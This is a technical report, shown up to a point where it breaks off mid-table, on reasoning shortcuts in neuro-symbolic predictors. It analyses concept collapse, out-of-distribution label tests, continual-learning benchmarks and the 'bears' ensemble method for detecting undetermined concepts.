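SENN hardly merged digits, and the CBM hardly merged concepts on the BDD-OIA driving scenes, where its collapse was 0.06. But that CBM had a label score of only 0.62, a concept score of 0.43 and a rule score of 0.42. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that it fit the data too poorly to show the bias and that a penalty for using many weights would increase the collapse.

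### Naming the concepts after training

If unnamed concepts were the only problem, a developer could fix it after training by matching each output to a concept. Bortolotti and colleagues measure how strongly each output correlates with each annotated digit. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to find the one-to-one pairing of outputs and digits with the highest total correlation.

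This works when the model has only permuted the digits, as in the CBM whose output 0 stood for 4. If each output corresponds to exactly one digit, one annotated image per digit is enough in principle to match all ten outputs to their digits, although a few more would protect against misread images.

Matching can't restore digits that the model has merged. Suppose one output represents all five even digits. The algorithm can give it the name of only one of them, such as 4, and must give the names 0, 2, 6 and 8 to outputs that the model never uses. The same happens with the odd digits, so only two of the ten digits can get the right name. If all digits are equally common, this gives a concept accuracy of 20 per cent and an average F1 of 0.07. Deep Symbolic Learning scored 20 per cent and 0.07 on parity, and DPL* scored 22 per cent and 0.07.

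The rule scores have a similar explanation. Only 4 of the 100 entries in such a model's table affect its training labels. If the other 96 are right about half the time, the rule gets about 52 per cent of all pairs right, close to the reported scores of 0.50 and 0.52. The learned rule may still be correct for the model's own two concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues show one CBM whose four used entries form an XOR table, the right rule for "even" and "odd".

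A person who looked at the images could give the two outputs those names. Bortolotti and colleagues accept that different concept vocabularies can suit the same task. This model would have the intended semantics if the intended concepts were parities instead of digits, but its extractor would still be useless for a task that needs the digits.

Matching can also fail when a model uses all ten outputs. SENN had a collapse of only 0.01 on parity, but its concept score after matching was 0.49. At least some outputs must therefore have represented a mixture of digits, which no one-to-one naming can separate.

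### Attempts to prevent joint shortcuts

Another test used computer-generated scenes from the Clevr dataset, each with two to four objects. The class depends on the objects' shapes, sizes, colours and materials, such as whether a scene has a large cube and a large cylinder. DeepProbLog, the CBM and DPL* all had a label score of 0.99, but their concept scores were between 0.19 and 0.25. The two learned rules scored 0.01 on 100 randomly chosen combinations of true concepts. There are about 86 million possible combinations and only 6,000 training images, so training probably covered almost none of the combinations in this test.

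Bortolotti and colleagues then tried several remedies on the CBM for parity:

- Concept supervision adds annotations of the digits.
- Rule supervision feeds true digits directly into the rule and trains it to give the correct label.
- The entropy penalty and reconstruction work as in the fixed-rule experiments.
- Contrastive learning trains the extractor to give the same concepts for cropped or blurred copies of an image, and different concepts for other images.

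Only concept supervision improved all three of the concepts, the rule and the collapse score. Contrastive learning reduced collapse but didn't make the concepts or the rule more accurate. The entropy penalty and reconstruction didn't improve the concepts or the rule, even when combined with contrastive learning.

In theory, reconstruction should prevent merging if only the concepts carry information about the digit, because a model can't redraw a 2 and a 4 from the same concept. But the decoder, the network that redraws the image, also receives variables for handwriting style, and nothing in training keeps information about the digit out of them.

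Rule supervision didn't help much either, because parity has reasoning shortcuts even when the model has the exact rule. DeepProbLog, which is given the rule, had a concept score of 0.43.

### Unseen pairs in the parity task

When training covers all 100 pairs, a model that merges the digits can still label every new image correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues also trained CBMs on a version of the task with no (even, odd) pairs. One possible joint shortcut replaces each digit with its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtracts the second parity from the first.

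| Pair of digits | In training? | Correct label | Parities | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (even, even) | Yes | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (odd, odd) | Yes | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (odd, even) | Yes | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (even, odd) | No | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |

Subtraction fits every training label but gives −1 for the unseen pairs. A classifier with two labels can't output −1, so it outputs whichever label training happened to leave in that entry of the rule.

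A fixed rule would prevent this error, although it wouldn't ensure correct digits. Suppose the model has the true parity rule and reads both digits with one network. To fit the training labels, it must either preserve the parity of all ten digits or reverse it for all ten. By our count, 19,531,250 readings do this, and all but one are shortcuts. They all label the 25 unseen pairs correctly, because they still read one digit as odd and the other as even, which gives an odd sum.

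The next table gives the CBM's F1 scores when it had to learn the rule. "Familiar" means the kinds of pairs in training, and "unseen" means the (even, odd) pairs.

| Concept supervision | Rule supervision | Labels, familiar | Rule, familiar | Labels, unseen | Rule, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
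| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Every unseen pair has the label 1, so a score of 0.01 means the CBM almost always answered 0. If training had left the missing entry to chance, we would expect about half the answers to be right. The model may have defaulted to 0 because two of the three kinds of training pair have that label.

The second row is puzzling. If the learned rule had given the correct label for all 100 pairs, the argument for a fixed rule would apply, and the model should have gotten the unseen pairs right. The rule supervision may have left out the unseen pairs, but then it is hard to see why adding rule supervision to concept supervision raised the label score from 0.40 to 0.97. Or the model may have used fractional concept scores that let it fit the training labels in another way.

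With both kinds of supervision, the rule score of 0.69 is also hard to reconcile with the label score of 0.97, since the labels come from the same rule. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the rule still lacks the intended semantics, but the scoring method could also explain the gap. No unseen pair has a true label of 0, so if the rule score is a macro average, which weights both labels equally, a single wrong prediction of 0 would roughly halve it. Two perfect runs and three nearly perfect ones would then average about 0.69, with a standard deviation close to the reported 0.27.

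### Correct concepts with a wrong rule

The third row of the table shows the limits of concept supervision. The CBM had annotations for every digit, but its label score on unseen pairs was only 0.40, which corresponds to labelling about a quarter of them correctly. The annotations trained the extractor to recognise a 4 and a 7, but they didn't train the rule that assigns a label to a 4 followed by a 7.

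The CBM has separate weights for each combination of two predicted digits. If the extractor is accurate, the combination (4, 7) never gets a high probability in training, so training barely corrects its weights. Even with perfect concepts, a rule table can give either label to each of the 25 unseen pairs. So 2²⁵, or about 34 million, rules fit the training data equally well, and only one is correct. More images of the familiar pairs, or more annotations of their digits, would not help choose among them.

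The same problem can arise when two concepts nearly always occur together. Suppose that in every training scene with a red light, the car ahead has also stopped. Even if the extractor recognised both perfectly, the learned rule could depend on either one. If it depended only on the car ahead, the vehicle would drive through a red light on an empty road, even though its "red light" concept was correct.

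## What out-of-distribution label tests can and cannot show

When a model learns its own rule, a wrong label on an unseen state may come from the concepts, the rule or both. When a neuro-symbolic predictor uses a correct, fixed rule, a wrong label must come from the concepts, so its labels on unseen states are evidence about its concepts. The strength of that evidence depends on the rule, the extractor and the tested states.

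### What a wrong label proves

A correct rule returns the correct label whenever the extractor predicts the true state with certainty, so a wrong label proves that the extractor did not do so. If the extractor predicts a single state for each input, at least one concept must be wrong on the mislabeled input, although the label alone may not show which one.

The conclusion is weaker when the extractor gives probabilities. Suppose it gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.4 each on an empty street. Both round to 0, which is correct, but DeepProbLog gives "neither" a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it predicts "stop" with a probability of 0.64. According to Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview, Logic Tensor Networks pick the most probable concept state before they choose a label, so they would get this case right.

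OOD label results for Semantic Loss should be interpreted more cautiously, because a trained classifier computes the labels without using the rule. Even if its labels are fully consistent with the concepts in training, they may not be on OOD inputs, so a wrong label may be due to an error in the classifier.

### What a correct label rules out

Let S be the training support and T the set of unseen states in the test. If a model labels all of them correctly, its concept assignment α must satisfy

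β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S or T.

This is the training condition with more states added. A perfect test score therefore rules out the same deterministic assignments that training on the tested labels would have, but not assignments that give the right label for the wrong reason.

If the extractor is unrestricted, a correct label for one state does not constrain its predictions for any other state. The label shows that the extractor predicted the tested state's concepts correctly only if no other state has the same label. In digit addition, the only pairs with a unique sum are (0, 0), which sums to 0, and (9, 9), which sums to 18, so a perfect score on all 100 pairs would confirm the concepts for only those two. In the driving task, a perfect score would confirm the concepts for only the "neither" state.

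Real tests also use a limited number of images. If a model correctly labels all 300 test images of one unseen state, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its label error on that state is below 1 per cent. An average over many states gives less assurance, because a model can score 97 per cent on the 100 digit pairs while getting three of them wrong every time. A tester therefore needs a separate score for each state.

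### Two sums that determine four digits

A label test works well in the two-sum digit example, where 60 readings of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 fit the training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The counts here are our own and assume that one network reads each digit separately.

The first test is (5, 5), with the correct sum 10. The network reads both images of a 5 the same way, so it can only get 10 by reading each as 5. Its readings of 4 and 5 must add up to 9 to fit the training data, so it must also read 4 correctly. The readings of 3 and 2 only have to add up to 5, which leaves 6 of the 60 possibilities.

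The second test is (5, 3), whose correct sum is 8. To get this sum, the network, which already reads 5 correctly, must also read 3 correctly. The training sum of 5 then determines how it reads 2, so only the correct reading of all four digits remains. This means the network's sums for the 12 other unseen pairs of these digits must also be correct, without further tests.

The choice of pairs matters more than their number.

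| Unseen pair tested on its own | Readings left out of 60 |
|---|---|
| (5, 4) or (2, 3) | 60 |
| (2, 2) or (3, 3) | 10 |
| (4, 4) or (5, 5) | 6 |
| One digit from each training sum, such as (5, 3) | 6 |

The pairs in the top row are training pairs in reverse order, so a network that reads digits separately gets them right automatically. A tester who chose both (5, 3) and (2, 4) would learn no more than from either one alone. The readings of these four digits add up to 14 in any model that fits the training data, so if the readings of 5 and 3 add up to 8, those of 2 and 4 add up to 6.

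For example, a model can read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4. It misreads every digit, yet it gets both training sums right. It also gets the right sum for six unseen pairs: (2, 3), (5, 4), and both orders of (2, 4) and (5, 3).

A failed test can reveal what the model has learned. The shortcut from the start of the report reads 5 as 6 and 3 as 1, so the model outputs 12 for (5, 5) and 7 for (5, 3). A tester who knows which digits the images show can work backwards from these sums. Half of 12 is 6, so the model reads 5 as 6, and 7 minus 6 is 1, so it reads 3 as 1. The training sums then give the readings of 4 and 2, so the tester can reconstruct the whole shortcut without looking at the predicted concepts.

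These deductions assume a factorised extractor. If a network processes both digits together, its output for (5, 5) doesn't show how it handles a 5 in other pairs. For such a network, 60 × 100 × 100 = 600,000 assignments fit the training data on these four states before the two tests. Nine pairs have the sum 10 and nine have the sum 8, so 60 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 assignments remain after the model passes both tests, compared with one for the factorised extractor.

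Even for the factorised extractor, the two tests cover only four digits. The model may still misread a 7, and detecting that would take another test, such as (7, 5).

### A driving test that rules out little

The next example uses the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" and an unrestricted extractor. The training data include every state except the one with both a pedestrian and a red light. A test adds images of this missing state, whose correct action is "stop". The table below shows how many states the extractor could predict for each true state without making a label error. Multiplying across a row gives the number of fitting assignments. We again calculated these figures ourselves.

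| Labels checked so far | Neither | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Both | Fitting assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| Plus the unseen state, under the same rule | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Plus all four states, under "stop only for pedestrians" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Plus all four states, under a rule that depends only on red lights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

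A perfect score on the unseen state rules out only the nine assignments that map it to "neither". The swapping and merging extractors both pass. If all fitting assignments were equally likely, passing the test would raise the chance that the concepts are correct from 1 in 36 to 1 in 27.

Assuming that all assignments are equally likely is unrealistic because training does not produce them at random. A picture with a pedestrian and a red light contains the visual cues for both. A network that has learned to output "red light" for either cue will probably do so here too, and the vehicle will stop. The network would fail the test only by outputting "neither", which is its least likely output. Models with wrong concepts may therefore pass more often than the uniform calculation implies, which would make the test even less informative.

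The general calculation needs two numbers. Let q be the chance before the test that the concepts are correct, and let s be the share of models with wrong concepts that would pass. If models with correct concepts always pass, then

P(correct concepts | pass) = q / (q + (1 − q)s).

With q = 0.5 and s = 0.95, passing raises the chance that the model is right only from 50 to 51 per cent. If 5 per cent of the wrong models would pass, it raises the chance to 95 per cent. A tester can't estimate s from the number of unseen states alone, because s depends on which shortcuts training tends to produce and whether those shortcuts produce wrong labels on the chosen states.

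### Changing the rule

A different rule can expose errors even on familiar states, as in the ambulance example that Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2023. Our driving task has only two concepts, so the ambulance's emergency rule becomes "stop only for pedestrians".

The swapping extractor now causes two kinds of mistake. It labels pedestrians as red lights, so the ambulance drives on, and it labels red lights as pedestrians, so the ambulance stops when it could go. The merging extractor never uses the pedestrian label, so the ambulance drives on whenever a pedestrian is in the road.

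The four assignments that pass the emergency test all recognise pedestrians correctly. They differ in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present, because the light does not affect the action in that case. A further rule that depends only on red lights removes this uncertainty.

But these new labels are concept annotations. To apply the rule "stop only for pedestrians", a person has to determine whether a pedestrian is present, which is the value of that concept. Likewise, the correct label under the red-light rule is the value of "red light". The two labels together give the complete concept state, so the original test on the unseen state adds nothing.

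A changed rule can also narrow down the possible readings without copying a concept so directly. In the digit example, asking for products on the two training pairs cuts the 60 readings to 4. Testing the sum of (5, 3) then leaves only the correct reading, because the other three don't give 8.

Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that when a model is trained on several rules over the same concepts, the rules act as a single combined rule. The same reasoning applies to tests under several rules, because a perfect test removes assignments the same way training does.

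### The emergency test on SDD-OIA

Bortolotti and colleagues carried out a test of this kind on SDD-OIA, their synthetic driving task. Its generator chooses an action, then a concept state that leads to it, and then renders a traffic scene. They trained five kinds of model under the ordinary rule and tested them on 1,000 scenes under a rule with an emergency exception. The exception lets the vehicle cross a red light and also changes the conditions for turning left and right. (The printed formula applies both the original and the alternative rule when there is no emergency, which is presumably a slip.)

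The table gives mean F1 scores over ten runs. The concept scores come from the ordinary test scenes, because the published results have no concept scores for the emergency scenes.

| Model | Labels, ordinary rule | Concepts, ordinary scenes | Labels, emergency rule | Drop in label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
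| CBM | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| CLIP model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Every model's label score fell under the new rule, as Bortolotti and colleagues had expected. But models with worse concept scores did not consistently lose more. The CLIP model had the lowest concept score, yet its label score fell the least. The CBM had the highest concept score but the lowest label score under the new rule. Across the five models, we calculate a correlation of −0.2 between concept score and label drop. Without the ordinary network, it is +0.6, so five averages are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

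The comparison also mixes models that handle a change of rule differently. A developer can replace the formula in DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks. The other three models have no explicit formula, so without retraining they would keep predicting actions by the old rule. For them, the drop would partly measure how often the old and new rules give different actions.

The CBM, for example, had annotations for nine concepts, including people and red and green lights, on about 700 training examples. These concepts matter most for the emergency exception, but the CBM's linear layer had learned to combine them under the ordinary rule, and better concepts could not correct that layer.

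Only the results for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks therefore come close to fitting the fixed-rule argument. Their concept scores differ by 0.03, while their label drops differ by 0.08. Shortcuts may well have contributed to both drops, but the published comparison does not include a model trained on full concept annotations and tested under the same emergency rule, which would have shown how much of each drop to expect without shortcuts.

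The rsbench suite can produce OOD data for other tasks too. Bortolotti and colleagues generated 200 OOD examples for the arithmetic task with two equations and 300 for the task with random logical formulas, but their tables don't report scores for these examples separately. For four-bit parity, a perfect score would have revealed little anyway, because a model that reverses two of the bits still predicts every label correctly.

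### Label and concept scores in continual learning

The clearest experimental evidence comes from continual learning, in which a model learns tasks in sequence and should still be able to do the earlier ones. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, trained DeepProbLog this way on two sets of tasks with known shortcuts, then tested it on new combinations of familiar concepts.

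In MNAdd-Shortcut, the model first learns four sums of even digits (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8) and then all sums of two odd digits. The out-of-distribution test has about 4,000 examples, including new pairs of even digits and pairs with one even and one odd digit.

In CLE4EVR, the model classifies pairs of rendered objects by whether they share a shape, a colour, both or neither. Each of the five tasks introduces two new shapes and two new colours. The OOD test has 300 images that combine objects in new ways, such as a red cube with a pink diamond.

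Marconato and colleagues compared several ways to limit forgetting:

- Restart trains a new model on each task and discards the old one.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises the new model for departing from the old model's predictions.
- DER++ replays stored examples with their labels and the old model's output scores.
- COOL, their own method, replays stored examples with the old model's concept predictions.

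The table gives accuracies in per cent for models trained with concept annotations on 10 per cent of their examples. "Familiar" refers to the ordinary test sets of all tasks.

| Method | Digits: familiar labels | Digits: familiar concepts | Digits: OOD labels | Objects: familiar labels | Objects: familiar concepts | Objects: OOD labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 59 | 50 | 13 | 39 | 18 | 14 |
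| LwF | 58 | 49 | 13 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| DER++ | 82 | 49 | 5 | 81 | 20 | 28 |
| COOL | 71 | 80 | 57 | 85 | 88 | 92 |

On the digits, the OOD test corrected a misleading result. DER++ had a better label score than COOL on familiar data, so a developer who looked only at that score would have preferred DER++. On unseen combinations, DER++ got 5 per cent of the sums right and COOL got 57 per cent. COOL also had much better concepts.

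We can predict the low score from the shortcut. Any wrong reading that fits all the training sums must raise 0, 2 and 4 by some amount and lower 6 and 8 by the same amount. Marconato and colleagues often found a shift of five, which reads 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. They suggest the network starts by misreading a handwritten 4 as a 9, which forces the other four errors.

The training sums of odd digits leave no such freedom, so the model reads all odd digits correctly and all even digits wrongly. If the two groups are equally common, its concept accuracy is 50 per cent. It gets every sum of an even and an odd digit wrong. Among unseen pairs of even digits, the errors cancel only when one digit is 0, 2 or 4 and the other is 6 or 8. If all unseen pairs are equally common and training includes both orders of its four even sums, the model gets 4 of the 67 unseen pairs right, or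 6 per cent. These predictions are close to DER++'s results of 49 and 5 per cent, although its label score of 82 per cent on familiar pairs shows that it had not fitted the sums perfectly.

Smaller differences in the OOD label score are harder to interpret. On the digits, Restart and DER++ had nearly the same concept accuracy, but Restart got 13 per cent of the OOD sums right and DER++ got 5 per cent. The final Restart model had trained only on odd digits, so its higher score cannot come from better knowledge of even digits. On the objects, Restart and LwF had concept accuracies of 18 and 17 per cent, but their OOD label scores were 14 and 45 per cent. The LwF score also had a standard deviation of 24 points across runs.

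Another limitation of the object test is that the correct answer for all 300 OOD images is "neither", so a model that always gave this answer would score 100 per cent without recognising anything. A model loses marks for giving different shapes or colours the same name, but one that consistently swapped the names "cube" and "cone" would pass. Even if the test covered every combination, with both equal and different objects, a model could pass with any of about 13 trillion one-to-one namings of the ten shapes and ten colours, only one of which is correct.

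The test can still detect concept collapse. A model can solve all five tasks by reusing the same two shape names and two colour names. Two shapes from different tasks then get different names about half the time, and so do two colours. The model should therefore answer "neither" for about a quarter of the OOD images. Without concept annotations, six of the eight methods that Marconato and colleagues tested scored between 23 and 28 per cent, which fits this explanation.

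In these experiments, a very low OOD label score, combined with good label scores on familiar data, was a strong sign of wrong concepts on the digits. But OOD label scores did not reliably rank models with similar concept accuracies. The tables also do not include concept accuracy on the OOD images, so the results compare OOD label scores with concept accuracy on familiar images.

### Other reasons for a lower score

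Label accuracy can drop without a reasoning shortcut. If the new images are blurred or come from another camera, an extractor with the right concepts may recognise them less often. Suppose its accuracy on single digits falls from 99 to 90 per cent. If errors are independent, it reads both digits correctly in 81 per cent of pairs instead of 98, and the accuracy of the sums falls by a similar amount. New backgrounds had a similar effect in the bird experiment.

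The pattern of errors can help distinguish a shortcut from image shift. A deterministic shortcut gives the same wrong answer every time a particular state appears, such as always answering 7 for 4 + 2. Image shift usually produces more varied answers. A tester can also compare accuracy on familiar and unseen states, each with familiar and new kinds of image. If accuracy falls on unseen states even with familiar kinds of image, image shift is an unlikely explanation. This comparison would still not distinguish a shortcut from an extractor that relies on concepts appearing together, since both fail on new combinations.

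Preprocessing can fail too. In CLE4EVR, a separate detector first finds the objects. Marconato and colleagues fine-tuned it only on images from the first task, and counted every test image with fewer than two detected objects as an error. On familiar data, the best label scores of DER++ and COOL were both about 85 per cent, although concept accuracy in that setting was 11 per cent for DER++ and 88 per cent for COOL. Missed objects may have limited both label scores.

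A new rule can also require a new concept. In the ambulance example, the new rule depends on whether there is an emergency. If the model must recognise an emergency from the image, it can fail because it never learned that concept, even if it recognises pedestrians and red lights perfectly.

Finally, the F1 score can change when labels become more or less common. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of the scenes that require a certain action and wrongly predicts the action in 20 per cent of the others. If half of all scenes require it, the F1 score is 0.80. If only a fifth do, the score is 0.62, even though the model's error rates are the same. This happens to match DeepProbLog's drop on SDD-OIA. It doesn't explain that drop, but it shows why researchers need to compare label frequencies before attributing a change in F1 to concepts.

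### When labels can replace concept annotations

Labels can replace concept annotations if the correct assignment is the only one the extractor can represent that gives the correct label on every training and tested state. What this requires depends mainly on the extractor.

If the extractor is unrestricted, a developer can certify a state only if it appears in training or in the test and no other state has the same label. If the test uses several rules, no other state may have the same combination of labels. The labels must therefore contain as much information as the concept annotations they replace.

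A factorised extractor can need far fewer tested states. If one network reads each digit separately, correct sums for the ten pairs of equal digits determine all ten readings, so all 100 pairs must be read correctly. This works only when the labels can rule out every incorrect way of reading the inputs. For XOR, no set of tested states is enough, because an extractor that reverses both bits still gets every label right.

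The argument also holds only if the rule is fixed and correct. A learned rule can fail on unseen pairs even when the concepts are correct, as in the parity experiment, and it can compensate for renamed concepts.

To choose an informative test, the tester must know which concept states occurred in training, which confusions the rule permits, and which new states would expose them. The tester must also find images of those new states, such as two images of a 5 for (5, 5), or street scenes that contain both a pedestrian and a red light. The tester then has concept annotations for those images and could compare them directly with the extractor's predictions. This comparison would also catch errors that don't affect the label. A data generator avoids the search, but it supplies the true concepts along with the images, so the direct comparison requires no extra annotation there either.

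A label test is more useful when the tester cannot see the model's concept predictions, for example because a supplier provides only final decisions. It can also save work when correct labels come from another source and the tester knows that the data cover all the necessary states, even without knowing which state each image shows. If someone draws pairs of digits independently and all digits are equally common, about 700 pairs give a 99 per cent chance of including every pair of equal digits. For a factorised extractor, correct sums on all the sampled pairs would then be enough, without any digit annotations.

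Street scenes rarely offer this kind of coverage. Pedestrians and traffic lights tend to appear at the same crossings, and some combinations of hazards are rare in ordinary driving footage. To check whether the data contain the missing combinations, a tester has to annotate at least some of the concepts.

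## Detecting shortcuts from disagreement and uncertainty

A tester without concept annotations or labels for new data can still compare several models trained on the same task. Suppose two models use the same fixed rule and label every training image correctly, but for one image the first predicts a pedestrian and the second a red light. Even without knowing what the image shows, the tester can conclude that at least one model is wrong. The tester cannot identify which from the training labels, so the task leaves this concept undetermined.

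### What disagreement and agreement prove

The argument only works for models that fit the labels. If each model gets 5 per cent of them wrong, some disagreement will come from ordinary mistakes. The models must also share a rule. Two CBMs that learn their own rules may disagree only because the same concept has a different name in each, which is harmless.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut. In two-bit XOR, where one network reads both bits, training should reach the correct and the reversed reading about equally often, so five independent models would all agree only 1 time in 16. But in the addition task with just the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), all ten Semantic Loss models apparently learned the same wrong reading, so training more models in the same way would not have exposed it.

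### How bears makes models disagree

Marconato and colleagues designed bears (short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts") to find disagreement that ordinary retraining misses. It builds an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions it averages:

1. Train a first predictor on the labels as usual.
2. Train a second one with the same label loss, plus a reward for concept predictions that differ from the ensemble's average.
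3. Repeat until the ensemble is large enough. The published experiments use 5 members for digits and shapes and 20 for the BDD-OIA driving scenes.
4. For a new input, average the members' probabilities.
5. Compute the entropy of the average for each concept. It is 0 if one value has all the probability, and highest if all values are equally likely.

The reward for member t is

KL( p_t ‖ (p₁ + … + p_t)/t ).

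Here p_t is the member's distribution over concept states, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The reward is 0 if all members agree and never exceeds log t. Two members that are certain of different states reach the maximum, log 2. A second, optional term rewards each member for its own uncertainty.

The label loss limits where the members can disagree. On an empty street, only "neither" gives the action "go", so a member that predicted anything else would get the label wrong. When a pedestrian is present, one member can call every hazard a red light and another can call every hazard a pedestrian. Averaging them gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. Neither member has learned both concepts, and averaging does not fix this, but the 0.5 warns the user that the concept prediction is uncertain.

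In theory, an ensemble may need as many members as there are fitting assignments to reach the highest possible entropy, but a few members with strongly conflicting readings are enough to signal a possible shortcut. The weight of the reward needs tuning because the members converge on one shortcut if it is too small and stop fitting the labels well if it is too large. Training is also slower, with each batch taking between six and seven times as long as with DeepProbLog alone in the published timings.

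### Calibration on familiar and unseen sums

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Marconato and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into bins by confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A model that is always 90 per cent confident but right only 40 per cent of the time has an ECE of 0.50.

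They tested bears on MNIST-Half, where the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The table compares each predictor alone, in an ordinary ensemble that encourages variety without using the concepts, and with bears. The figures are expected calibration errors (ECEs), where lower is better, averaged over five runs.

| Predictor | Labels, familiar sums | Concepts, familiar sums | Labels, unseen sums | Concepts, unseen sums |
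|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| with ordinary ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| with bears | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| with ordinary ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| with bears | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| with ordinary ensemble | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
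| with bears | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

On familiar sums, the single predictors had almost perfectly calibrated labels but badly calibrated concepts, so their label confidence did not reveal the shortcut. Bears roughly halved the concept error. The ordinary ensembles changed it little, probably because most of their members had learned the same shortcut.

The absolute values need some caution. Marconato and colleagues report concept accuracy of about 43 per cent on familiar sums and 40 per cent on unseen ones. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.60 on average, but the table lists 0.87, which may be because the two measurements count concepts differently. Comparisons within a column should be safer because they use the same measure.

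Bears also raised a false alarm. It gave high entropy to every digit except 0, which the paper's main text describes as the only digit the task determines. But the task also determines the 1, because 0 + 0 = 0 determines the 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 then determines the 1. The paper's appendix acknowledges this. If one network reads each digit separately, high entropy on the 1 is therefore unnecessary. High entropy is a reason to inspect a concept, but it doesn't prove that the task leaves the concept undetermined.

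On BDD-OIA, bears lowered DeepProbLog's expected calibration error (ECE) on concepts from 0.84 to 0.58, while the best alternative lowered it to 0.68. For the concepts behind "move forward" and "stop", such as people and red lights, bears lowered the ECE from 0.75 to 0.14.

### Choosing which objects to annotate

If entropy is high for the ambiguous concepts, a developer can also use it to decide where annotations would help most. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a Kandinsky task similar to Kand-Logic. They began with annotations for ten red squares, then in each round annotated the shape and colour of the ten objects with the highest entropy.

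Concept accuracy passed 90 per cent after 50 queries when the objects were chosen using the uncertainty from bears. It levelled off at about 75 per cent with DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, which was no better than choosing objects at random. A single model that is confident in its shortcut has little uncertainty to guide the choice.

The choice of objects may not explain the whole difference. Three shapes and three colours make only nine kinds of object, and if these are equally common, 50 random picks include all nine about 97 per cent of the time. The random strategy therefore probably had an example of each kind. The bears runs also used an ensemble instead of a single model, and weighted the annotations differently. The comparison does not include a bears ensemble with randomly chosen objects, which would have separated these effects.

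### Why independent concepts cannot express this doubt

Training a single model to be uncertain whenever the task is ambiguous doesn't work for most neuro-symbolic predictors, because they give each concept its own probability and multiply the results. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that common loss functions push such models towards overconfidence.

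Two-bit XOR shows the difficulty. Suppose the two images show different digits, so the label is 1. If p and q are the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1, the model gives the correct label a probability of

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The labels do not distinguish the states 01 and 10, so a shortcut-aware model would give each a probability of 0.5. Each bit would then be 1 with probability 0.5. But suppose a model treats the bits as independent, with probabilities p and q of being 1. When p = q = 0.5, it gives all four states 0.25, including 00 and 11, which have the wrong label, so the correct label gets only 0.5. To raise this to 1, both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) must be 0, so one bit must be certainly 1 and the other certainly 0, which puts all the probability on either 01 or 10.

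Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained an independent model on this task 20 times in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. All 20 runs learned the labels, but 11 learned the reversed digits, close to the even split expected from the symmetry.

They also proved that any independent extractor can divide its probability among states with the same label only if those states have the same values for some concepts and include every combination of the others. In the driving task, the extractor can be certain of a pedestrian and unsure about the red light, because "pedestrian only" and "both" each mean "stop".

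Bears avoids the limit because an average of models that each treat the bits as independent need not treat them as independent. If one member predicts 01 and another predicts 10, the average gives those two states a probability of 0.5 each and the other two states 0. Bears has to average the members' joint distributions, because averaging each bit first and then multiplying would again give every state 0.25.

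### Flexible models need a suitable loss

A model that can represent this uncertainty will not necessarily learn to do so. Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that the independence assumption is not a problem in practice, using a task whose label is 0 only if both digits are 1. Van Krieken and colleagues replied that this task has no shortcut if one network reads both digits. The pair (1, 1) determines how the network must read a 1, and the mixed pairs then determine how it must read a 0.

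They compared three extractors on both tasks. The independent one multiplies separate probabilities for the two digits, the joint one assigns a probability directly to each of the four states, and the sequential one predicts the first digit and then the second given the first. The ordinary loss rewards only correct labels, while the uniform loss rewards equal probabilities for all states that fit the label. Accuracies are percentages.

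| Extractor and loss | XOR: labels | XOR: concepts | XOR: concept ECE | No shortcut: labels | No shortcut: concepts | No shortcut: concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 100 | 45 | 0.55 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |
| Independent, uniform | 51 | 46 | 0.29 | 71 | 46 | 0.30 |
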